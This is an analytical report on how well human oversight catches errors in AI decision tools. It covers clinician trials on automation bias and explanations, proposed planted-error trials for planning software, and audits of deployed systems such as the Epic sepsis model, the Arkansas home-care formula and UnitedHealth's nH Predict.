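An accurate explanation of a model protects a patient only if the doctor who reads it rejects the model's bad advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this on several hundred clinicians at hospitals in 13 American states. The survey ran from April 2022 to January 2023, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, and each clinician worked through nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI model suggested diagnoses for most of the cases. The researchers randomly chose some clinicians to also see which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

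Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises a study in which clinicians were right 4.4 percentage points more often with a standard model and its explanations than when they worked alone. When they used models that the researchers had deliberately biased, their accuracy fell 11.3 points below the unaided level, and explanations did not undo the harm.

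According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations shown to the clinicians highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a coloured patch over a bone means little to a doctor who doesn't already suspect the model. The doctor has to work out that the model is responding to signs of old age, then decide that this makes the diagnosis unreliable, while also thinking about the patient's lungs. So even a faithful explanation can fail to alert a doctor to the error, and the tests in the previous section can't show whether it will.

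### Faulty advice from language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, and doctors can question them. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could look at ChatGPT-4o's recommendations but didn't have to. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

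Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice included errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points, and it was 18 points for the share of cases in which the physician's first choice was correct. Both groups had sound advice on three of the cases, so the gap on the cases with faulty advice was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians who avoided the errors may never have seen them. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with faulty advice than they would have with none.

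A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested whether warnings could protect doctors from such errors. This time all 72 physicians, who also had AI training, received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families. The physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 points.

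A warning on each case is promising because it directs the doctor to the advice that most needs checking. But the researchers planted the errors, and other models may spot a planted error more easily than the kind language models tend to make. If the hospital's software had filled in a pending lactate result as normal, as in the sepsis example, all three models would read the same false value and might well show a green light.

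### When doctors ignore good advice

A doctor can also go wrong by rejecting correct advice. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* that compared this mistake with accepting wrong advice. Between February and August 2023, 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans. They worked under three conditions: without AI, with the AI's prediction alone, and with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI was right on 80% of scans.

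Ignoring correct advice reduced the readers' performance more than following wrong advice did. This depends partly on how often the AI was right, because readers had four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. Suppose a reader rejects 20% of correct advice and follows 40% of wrong advice. On 100 scans, the mistakes would be:

| Share of the AI's advice that is wrong | Good advice rejected | Bad advice followed |
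|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 2 |
| 20% | 16 | 8 |
| 50% | 10 | 20 |

The reader behaves identically in every row, yet distrust looks like the main problem in the first two and blind trust in the third. The language-model trials used the error rate in the third row. They are good evidence that doctors accept bad advice, but a hospital can't use them to predict how often this will happen with a tool that is usually right. A reader who meets an error only once in 20 scans may also stop looking for errors, which would raise the 40%.

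When the AI was right and its annotations were visible, the odds of a correct reading were 1.84 times as high as without AI. For someone who is right on 80% of scans unaided, this would mean about 88%. Readers also found the annotated version more useful than the plain prediction. But the 1.84 figure doesn't show that annotations help readers catch the AI's mistakes, because it covers only scans on which the AI was right and compares annotated AI with no AI. The annotations also didn't save a significant amount of time, perhaps because readers stopped to check them.

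An earlier trial also suggests that good advice goes unused. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), 50 American physicians worked with their usual resources, either with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Physicians who had the model may have dismissed its suggestions or asked it questions that were too narrow.

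Results from controlled studies may not carry over to a busy hospital. EMJ's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* describes a study of 9,954 head CT scans from routine work at one medical centre in 2021. AI did not significantly improve the radiologists' accuracy or speed up their reports. The software is now old, but the study covered ordinary working conditions, in which radiologists have the patient's notes, colleagues to ask and many other things to do.

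### Why explanations help in some trials and not in others

Some explanations give the reader more to check than others. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. Some had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms, with its mistakes left in.

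| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points, could be chance | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first | +2.5 points, could be chance | 63–80% for the first |
| Step-by-step reasoning leading to a diagnosis | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

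Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, but the last column gives little support for Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that it helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists agreed with the model 30.4% of the time if they saw its reasoning and 30.6% if they saw hardly any explanation. The benefit may have come largely from cases where GPT-4 was right and its reasoning convinced the radiologist. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three forms were equally right or equally wrong.

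The lists of five diagnoses are more worrying, because radiologists mostly went along with a wrong first entry. A list might have been expected to help, since doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too soon. The comparison between forms of advice is rough, because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each form, and not always on the same ones. Some radiologists would also have reached the same wrong diagnosis unaided.

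Clinicians in another 2026 experiment did best with no explanation. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports on the work, by Xu and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. Clinicians listed possible diagnoses for skin conditions, and people without medical training judged whether moles were cancerous. Participants saw the model's prediction and confidence, either alone or with similar images, a heat map or an explanation written by a language model.

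Every kind of explanation made the untrained participants more accurate, mainly because they deferred to the AI. The written explanations made them more confident even when the model was wrong, and people often found vague reasons more convincing than specific ones. Vague reasons also make errors harder to catch, because they contain little that a reader could check. A planning draft that says an extension "respects the character of the area" is harder to fault than one that says it leaves a two-metre gap to the next house.

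Pictures explaining the AI's predictions added little in two smaller studies. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, a further gain that could be due to chance. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, ten sonographers estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. Seeing the model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. The sonographers varied in how much they trusted and used the explanations, so an average can hide people who did worse with an explanation.

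The trials used different models and tasks, so generalizing from them is risky. Still, nearly all the benefit in these two studies came from the prediction, and none of the trials gives good evidence that an explanation makes specialists better at rejecting wrong advice. This weakens one of the main arguments for post-hoc explanation, that it lets a doctor tell good advice from bad. The argument that explanations help auditors find faults across many cases doesn't depend on whether they help doctors in this way.

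### Experience, timing and the effort of checking

Experienced radiologists resist wrong advice better than inexperienced ones, but they still often follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the grades, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

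| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A hospital might therefore want its most experienced staff to check the AI's advice, but it may have bought the AI because it has too few experienced staff. Junior doctors on a night shift may rely on the AI most.

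In the skin study, participants relied more on the AI if they saw its explanation before forming their own view. HospiMedica reports that asking users to commit to a first diagnosis might reduce this reliance. But someone who has already written down a diagnosis may be slower to give it up when the AI is right, and in the brain-scan trial, ignoring good advice was the more serious mistake. Committing first seems most useful where the software is often wrong or where a wrong answer is hard to reverse.

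Some tools leave clinicians no time to check the advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested software that made suggestions aloud during a consultation, while the physician was still gathering information, and found a sign of over-reliance. Most earlier randomised trials had used complete case descriptions, which doctors can reread.

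People are also more likely to defer when advice is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review. Time pressure should make this worse, because people in a hurry skip even a three-minute check, but the trials provide little direct evidence of this. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case in both groups, far more than a doctor has when approving a long queue of prescriptions, and still accepted many of the errors.

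### Losing the skill to check

All these trials measured people who had learned to do the task without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to that skill after AI is introduced. Four centres in Poland had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, but doctors still did some examinations without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 from the three months after.

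Because the study was not randomised, the patients in the later period may have differed, or doctors may have used the software on the cases where they expected to find something. The fall also came quickly for doctors who had each done thousands of colonoscopies, which makes a loss of ability less likely than a change of habit, such as waiting for the software to highlight things. Either would have the same effect on patients examined without the software.

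If the effect is real, it undermines human oversight gradually and without any visible failure. A hospital can watch for this by having each doctor do a share of examinations unaided and tracking how many growths they find. Planning services have no such figure, but they could ask officers to assess a few applications each month without the tool and have a colleague compare the constraints and policies the officers identified with those in the council's records.

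### What clinicians want to know

Developers often give doctors more information about a model to help them catch its errors, but interviews suggest that doctors don't find much of it useful. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed conversations held in 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts tended to offer technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians cared more about how to act on an output within their existing work, and their needs varied with their role. They valued a tool that told them something new about the patient.

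The sepsis alert might include a note telling the nurse that the lactate result is still pending and to check the score again when it arrives. The note gives the nurse a way to catch the error. It is also quicker to read than a chart of the credit assigned to each of 30 inputs, which may not show that the test is missing.

The clinicians learned how a tool behaved by trying it out. They largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions, yet reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors. This is a concern because a hospital may be relying on clinicians to notice errors that they assume it has already checked for. Sixteen interviews can't show how common the problem is, but a hospital could easily ask staff whom they would tell about a wrong output and what would happen next.

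### What the planning pilots measured

The planning pilots mainly measured time. The government's stated aim for PlanAssist, in *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, was to cut the average wait for a householder decision from eight weeks to four. Larter and Thacker report that assessment time fell by "up to" 58% in the three test councils, so 58% is the best result, not the average. A cut of that size would reduce a four-hour assessment to about an hour and 40 minutes. Blake notes that nobody has independently verified the source or scope of the 58% figure.

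The figure doesn't show whether a saving of this size comes from less typing and searching, which would be welcome, or from less time looking at the drawings. Blake writes that officers still assess every problem the tool flags. This guards against false alarms, but not against a tree preservation order that the tool missed.

PlanAI produced larger savings on consultation summaries. Its first trial cut the work from hours to minutes, a saving of 98.6%. According to MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), that trial used three consultations on supplementary guidance in Greater Cambridge. The developers had trained the model on 15 years of the area's own consultation data. MHCLG then paid £45,000 to test it with five other authorities and later reported a saving of around 90%. That is still large, but it leaves about seven times as much work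 as in the first trial.

Officers in the five authorities checked whether the summaries captured the responses and found faults, including the comments attached to the wrong policies in Greenwich. Nobody reported how many faults the officers missed. To find an omission, an officer has to read the comments, which is the work the tool is meant to save. Suppose 30 of 3,000 comments mention flooding on one lane and the summary leaves it out. An officer who reads 100 comments at random has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one of the 30 (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63), and then has to notice that the summary doesn't mention the flooding.

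Greater Cambridge also uses a version that summarises each comment as a resident submits it and lets the resident correct the summary before finishing the form. This is a good way to catch errors because the resident knows best what the comment meant. Some residents will accept a poor summary to get the form finished, and residents can't check the combined report, but the council gets thousands of checks without using officers' time.

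According to MHCLG's figures, about a third of Extract's outputs needed more than minor edits, so officers were not simply approving every output. To estimate how many errors they missed, a council could have two officers check the same batch separately. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the batch probably contains about 30 errors (20 × 15 ÷ 10), and the two officers together found 25 of them. The true number would be higher if some errors are hard for everyone to see.

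### A trial with planted errors

Neither MHCLG's accounts of PlanAI nor Blake's account of PlanAssist mentions a trial in which researchers planted errors and counted how many the officers caught. The London Assembly's *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs* (2026) says its planning committee is still investigating the use of AI in planning. The committee could ask for such a trial, which the expansion of PlanAssist to 15 councils would make practical.

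Each council could lend four officers, making 60 in total, and each officer would assess the same 20 past householder applications from other areas. Using past cases means no homeowner suffers if an officer misses something. A panel of experienced officers would first agree on the facts, constraints and policies in each case. The researchers would then put one error into the tool's draft for four of the 20 applications.

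| Planted error | How an officer could catch it |
|---|---|
| The draft describes a drawing that the applicant has replaced | Compare it with the latest drawing |
| "Should normally" in a policy becomes "must" | Open the policy |
| The draft leaves out a conservation area | Check the council's map |
| The summary of a neighbour's letter omits the main objection | Read the letter |

The first 20 officers would work without the tool. This group is essential because officers also overlook constraints and misread letters unaided, and the tool is a danger only if it makes this worse. The next 20 would see the tool's draft and recommendation from the start. The last 20 would record a provisional decision and their main reasons before seeing the draft, because Maltby and Leow do not say whether officers form their own view before they see the recommendation.

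Researchers would count the planted errors that remained in each final report, the correct statements that officers wrongly removed, and the time taken. Without the second count, a group that distrusted everything would appear to do very well. With 80 planted errors in each of the two groups using the tool, the trial could reliably detect a difference as large as 40% against 60% of errors caught, but not 55% against 60%. Differences between individual officers would make the estimates somewhat less certain.

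Officers should know that the trial is testing the tool but not how many drafts contain errors, because anyone told to expect four will keep looking until they find four. Officers will probably still be more careful in a trial than in normal work with a full caseload. After the trial, a council could occasionally put a test case into the ordinary queue and withdraw it before anyone issues a decision.

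If officers caught most misquoted policies but few missing conservation areas, the remedy would be an automatic check rather than more training or a longer explanation. The supplier could have ordinary software check every site against the council's map and list every constraint beside the draft, including those the language model had not used.

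## Whether audits and records have exposed faults in systems in use

Researchers can plant errors only in a trial. Faults in systems already affecting people's care were discovered less predictably, usually because someone outside the supplier obtained data, a formula or internal papers.

### A score that predicted cost instead of need

Many American health systems use a risk score to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as more time with nurses. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used score. A large teaching hospital had calculated it for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, and the researchers could link the scores to diagnoses, test results and bills.

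Researchers compared patients to whom the model had given the same score. If the score measured need, these patients should have been about equally ill, whatever their race. At the score that qualified patients for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The developer had trained the model to predict the cost of care. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because Black patients found it harder to get care. Correcting the bias would have raised the share of enrolled patients who were Black from 18% to 47%.

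The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so testing it against cost would not have revealed the fault. A single patient's record would not have revealed it either, because the bills and the calculation would have been correct. The researchers didn't need the model's code to find the fault, but they did need to know what the model was built to predict and to have a separate measure of how ill people were.

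The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted illness as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals had access to the Epic Sepsis Model through their record software, but few outsiders had tested it. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared its scores for 38,455 hospital stays with the patients' outcomes. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model caught only a third of sepsis cases. It raised alerts in 18% of stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

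The hospital held both the scores and the outcomes, so it could run this test without Epic's permission to inspect the model.

A later Michigan study used the times in the records to measure how accurate sepsis scores were before staff had begun to test or treat for sepsis. A score may rise because a doctor has already ordered antibiotics or a blood culture, in which case the alert gives the doctor no new information. When the researchers left out scores from after that point, the AUC fell from 0.62 to about 0.5, no better than guessing. An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown this, nor would a log that kept each patient's highest score without its time.

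Epic released a revised model in 2022 that relied less on antibiotic orders, and it advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Local training should make the model fit each hospital's patients better, but a good result at one hospital is then weak evidence of how well the version at another works. Each hospital therefore has to repeat the Michigan test on its own version.

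In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) examines the cost-based score and the Epic model as examples of an "accountability vacuum", in which nobody is clearly responsible for validating, monitoring and correcting a clinical system. In both cases, the fault was found by researchers who had chosen to look for it.

### Home care formulas in Arkansas and Idaho

In 2016, Arkansas began using a formula to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. A nurse filled in a long questionnaire about each person, and the formula placed them in a group with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse could not tell her why.

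Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the litigation exposed two errors. The company that wrote the software had used a version of the formula that ignored diabetes. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. In 2017, the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the formula in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, because the state had not properly consulted the public before adopting it. A judge struck the rule down the following year, and Arkansas later replaced the system.

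Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When budgets fell, the state refused to explain the calculation and called it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union sued, and a court ordered the state to disclose the formula. The plaintiffs' experts found that the state had thrown out about two thirds of the records it meant to use to build the formula, because they contained errors or made no sense. In 2016, the court ruled that the state's method violated the right to a fair process, and a settlement required a new one.

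These formulas were simple enough for an expert to read, so they would have passed part of Rudin's test, but they failed the other part because their owners did not disclose them. People receiving care could not have found the errors from their decision letters, however carefully the state had filed them. To find the errors, someone had to compare the software with the formula it was supposed to follow in Arkansas, and examine the data behind the formula in Idaho.

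### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Medicare is the American public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. More than half of those eligible choose Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer provides the cover. These insurers often require *prior authorization*, which means they must approve care before the patient receives it.

naviHealth, which belongs to the parent company of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, uses a program called nH Predict for patients who need a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, explains that it compares a new patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care the person should need. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until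 he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit from November 2023.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care that doctors considered necessary. The company disputes this and says the program doesn't make coverage decisions. The surviving claims concern contracts in which it told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make these decisions. The court therefore has to establish who made them, which is a separate question from the program's accuracy.

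Press reports often give nH Predict a 90% error rate. Potter explains that this figure comes from the complaint and refers to the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody would know whether the other 9,980 denials were wrong, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.2% to almost 100%. Independent doctors could narrow this range by reviewing a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would usually give an estimate within five percentage points of the truth.

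The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), which drew on more than 280,000 pages from three insurers, also leaves causes uncertain. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of its reviews. According to the minutes of one internal committee, a different automated model had produced faster reviews and more denials. The internal committee attributed the extra denials to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That may be true, but the minutes aren't enough to establish whether the evidence justified the denials.

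In July, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare about newer figures from the health department's inspector general. In June 2024, the company denied 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. When patients or their providers appealed denials for skilled nursing facilities, the company reversed 99.7% of those denials.

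The 66% figure is not evidence against nH Predict, because the defendants said in a sworn statement to the Minnesota court that naviHealth does not use the program for rehabilitation hospitals, and the court accepted this. A strict policy or pressure on staff could also produce high denial rates, with or without an algorithm. The 99.7% figure concerns a type of facility where the program is used, and it suggests that many initial decisions were wrong or rested on incomplete paperwork, but it doesn't show which of them followed the program's advice.

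Internal documents may reveal more than logs do. Potter reports that naviHealth's target for 2023 was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the program projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, a log could name a human reviewer for every denial without showing how little freedom the reviewer had.

The March order in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2026) gives the plaintiffs access to much of this material:

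| UnitedHealth must hand over | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works and what it was meant to achieve | The program's data, rules and source code |
| Documents on its oversight by the company's AI Review Board | The medical guidelines behind it |
| Performance reviews, pay and discipline for the staff who recommend care | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
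| Records of government investigations into its use | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

The company has to produce documents going back to 2017, two years before it adopted the program, so the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after. These documents may be enough for a dispute about who decided. But if nH Predict contained a coding mistake like the one in Arkansas, the plaintiffs probably could not find it from them.

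According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*, the company got an extra month because some records went back nearly nine years. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert disclosures to mid-October. Almost three years after the lawsuit began, no court has decided whether the program replaced the doctors.

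### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, seldom required prior authorization until 2026. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which began on 1 January in six states, introduced it for 13 services that the government considers prone to waste or fraud. Six technology companies use AI to help review the requests. A human clinician must review every denial.

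In January, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, for records of the pilot. EFF sued for them in March and published about 1,000 pages in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 further pages on 27 October. The records on EFF's case page include contracts, status reports, complaints from doctors' offices, and letters from CMS to four of the six companies.

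Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, quotes the letters, which date from the pilot's first three months.

| Company and state | What CMS raised | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaited a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of three | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | The company had sent no decision letters to patients or providers | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said it was meeting deadlines by 28 February |
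| Virtix, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | The online portal was still not working after an extension | None in the release |

Most of these are faults in the service around the AI. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* likewise traces some delays to the Ohio portal and to billing mismatches in Arizona. But a delay can leave a patient in pain whether or not the AI caused it. EFF found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days, and several doctors' offices in Ohio described patients crying while they waited. Two dates for each request are enough to find delays like these.

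It is harder to tell whether the companies refused care that patients needed. EFF found that two of them denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that Virtix denied more than it approved. The programme targets services that CMS already suspects are wasteful, so a high denial rate might mean the programme is working. Hanson points out that the letters do not show that patients lost necessary care.

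Approval rates can also mislead. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready, so those approvals would not be evidence of careful review.

The most quoted figures concern Texas, and they come from officials rather than the released records. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that 62% of requests there were approved initially and 84% after human review. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) concludes that reviewers reversed more than half of what the machine did not approve, since 22 of every 38 such requests were later approved.

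The arithmetic is right, but the figures have at least three possible explanations. The software may have recommended refusing 38 requests, and clinicians may have corrected 22 mistakes. Or the software may have approved only the simple requests and passed the rest to clinicians without a recommendation, as a cautious system should. Or doctors' offices may have left out documents at first and supplied them later. CMS officials favour something like the last explanation, and expect approvals to rise as doctors get used to the paperwork. A decision record with separate fields for the software's output, the clinician's decision and any new documents would show which of these happened.

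The contracts exposed a different weakness, which neither the code nor the case records would have revealed. The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when it doesn't pay for a service, up to 20% according to EFF's complaint. They lose the payment if the patient wins an appeal. CMS says that quality scores guard against wrongful denials, but EFF found that a low score cuts payment rates by only 5% to 10%, so a company due $200 for a denial would still receive at least $180.

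CMS threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer, which Hanson describes as oversight working as intended. But the public learned of the letters about seven months after the last one was sent, and only because EFF had sued. The pilot is still running, though its current funding expires on 11 December and some members of Congress want to end the pilot.

### How often outsiders can check

These checks required a teaching hospital's data, a research team's time or a court order. Most buyers and patients have to start with what the maker publishes.

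Public documents about medical AI products often disclose very little. Fehr and colleagues (2024) scored 14 AI radiology products with European certification on how much their public documents disclosed about training data, testing, risks and limits. The scores ranged from 6% to 61%, with a median of 29%. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, public summaries for 1,012 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had reviewed scored an average of 3.3 points out of 17. Regulators see more than the public does, so a device with a thin summary may still have been tested, but a hospital can't tell from that summary whether the test patients resembled its own.

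Nonalgorithmic reports that from 28 December, certified health record software in the United States will no longer have to provide 31 facts about each predictive tool, including how the developer validated it. Hospitals can still ask for these facts in their contracts.

After launch, the staff who use a system are well placed to notice that it is getting worse. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight. Yesil concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent". That conclusion is too strong, because the researchers may have left such monitoring out of their reports. With only 12 studies, as many as 22% of all deployments could have such a mechanism, even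 if the sample were random and the reports complete (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). Still, the researchers described these projects in detail, so the omission suggests that they either had no such mechanism to report or did not think it worth reporting.

In planning, the main public source is the UK government's register of algorithmic tools. Central government departments have to publish entries, but councils can choose whether to. A council without an entry may still use AI, so the number of planning entries is a poor guide to how many councils do.

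Leeds City Council willingly disclosed a lot in its published entry for Xylo Core, but an outsider still couldn't check much of it. The entry gives an accuracy figure without stating how many applications the testers used or what counted as an error. It mentions a "comprehensive suite of bias evaluations" but gives no results. The passage on how well the software removes personal details stops mid-sentence. The council's data protection assessment was still under way in September 2025, two months before publication, and the entry gives no later update.

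The register entry lists misread policies and stolen data among the risks, but omits the error officers are least likely to catch, which is the tool leaving out a relevant policy or constraint. The council also hoped to reduce complaints and appeals and cut decision times by 30%. Anyone could check whether it did so if it published figures from before and after the pilot. Residents can learn from the register that the tool exists and whom to ask about it, but they would need the test results or a set of real cases to find a fault.

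No audit of a planning tool in England has yet exposed a fault the way the Michigan study did for a sepsis tool. Officers have found errors while testing tools, as in Greenwich, and a Dutch court made the government disclose the assumptions behind its software for nitrogen permits. The English tools are new and little has been published about them, so the lack of known faults is weak evidence that they have none.

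### Which evidence found which fault

| Fault | What it took to find it | Would a log of single decisions have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The risk score used cost as a stand-in for need | Scores, costs and illnesses for thousands of patients, and knowledge of the target | No, because every record would have looked correct |
| The Epic model missed most sepsis cases | Scores and outcomes for thousands of stays | Only after someone combined the records and added the outcomes |
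| The Epic model followed doctors' suspicions | The same data, with the times of scores, tests and treatment | Only if it kept the times |
| Arkansas's software mishandled two conditions | The software and the formula it was supposed to follow | No, though a log could have helped to find those affected |
| Idaho built its formula on bad data | The formula and the original data | No |
| WISeR companies answered late | The dates of requests and decisions | Yes |
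| WISeR companies gain from denials | The contracts and the payment rules | No |

Data on many cases exposed the three faults in the risk score and the Epic model, and nobody needed the code. This supports London's emphasis on testing, provided that testers look beyond the target the developer chose. The code or formula was essential in the two disputes over home care, which supports Rudin's position. An outsider might have noticed that people with cerebral palsy were losing hours of care, but would have needed to examine the formula to learn whether this was a mistake or a policy.

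Only the late answers would have shown up directly in a log of every decision, so the case for keeping one looks weaker than its supporters might hope. But the Michigan researchers could not have run their tests if the hospital had overwritten its scores. Logs provide the data for an audit, though someone still has to carry it out, and they help to find the people affected by a known fault.

Seven faults are too few to rank the methods. They are also only the faults that became known, mostly where patients had lawyers or researchers had data. A fault that affected one patient in 5,000 would be unlikely to show up in a hospital's statistics, and a detailed record of that patient's case might be the only way to find it. Faults found this way would rarely be reported in a journal or reach a court, so the table may understate how useful case records are.

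### Measuring what routine logging adds

Researchers could settle much of this with a direct comparison. They could take a year of past data from a hospital's sepsis software and make copies with known faults. In one copy, a laboratory's results stop arriving. In another, one ward runs an old version of the model, and in a third, alerts go to nurses who have finished their shifts. Some safety teams would get the patients' notes and the monthly alert totals, which most hospitals already have. Others would also get the full decision log. Some copies would contain no fault, so that the researchers could also count false reports of faults.

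The researchers would measure how many faults each team found, how long it took, and how many of the affected patients it identified. They would also need to record the cost, including staff hours spent searching the logs. A similar trial for planning could use old applications with outdated drawings and misplaced boundaries.

If teams with logs found eight in ten faults and teams without logs found three in ten, hospitals would have a strong reason to search their logs routinely. If both groups found the same faults, but the teams with logs traced 95% of the affected patients and the others only 40%, hospitals should still keep logs, but could wait to search them until a fault had been found some other way.

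A public list of faults in working systems would be a cheaper source of evidence. For each fault, the hospital, insurer or council would state what first revealed it, how long it had gone unnoticed, and which missing record would have exposed it sooner. CMS could start with the four companies it wrote to, since it already has their status reports and at least two of their replies.

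## What health regulation requires

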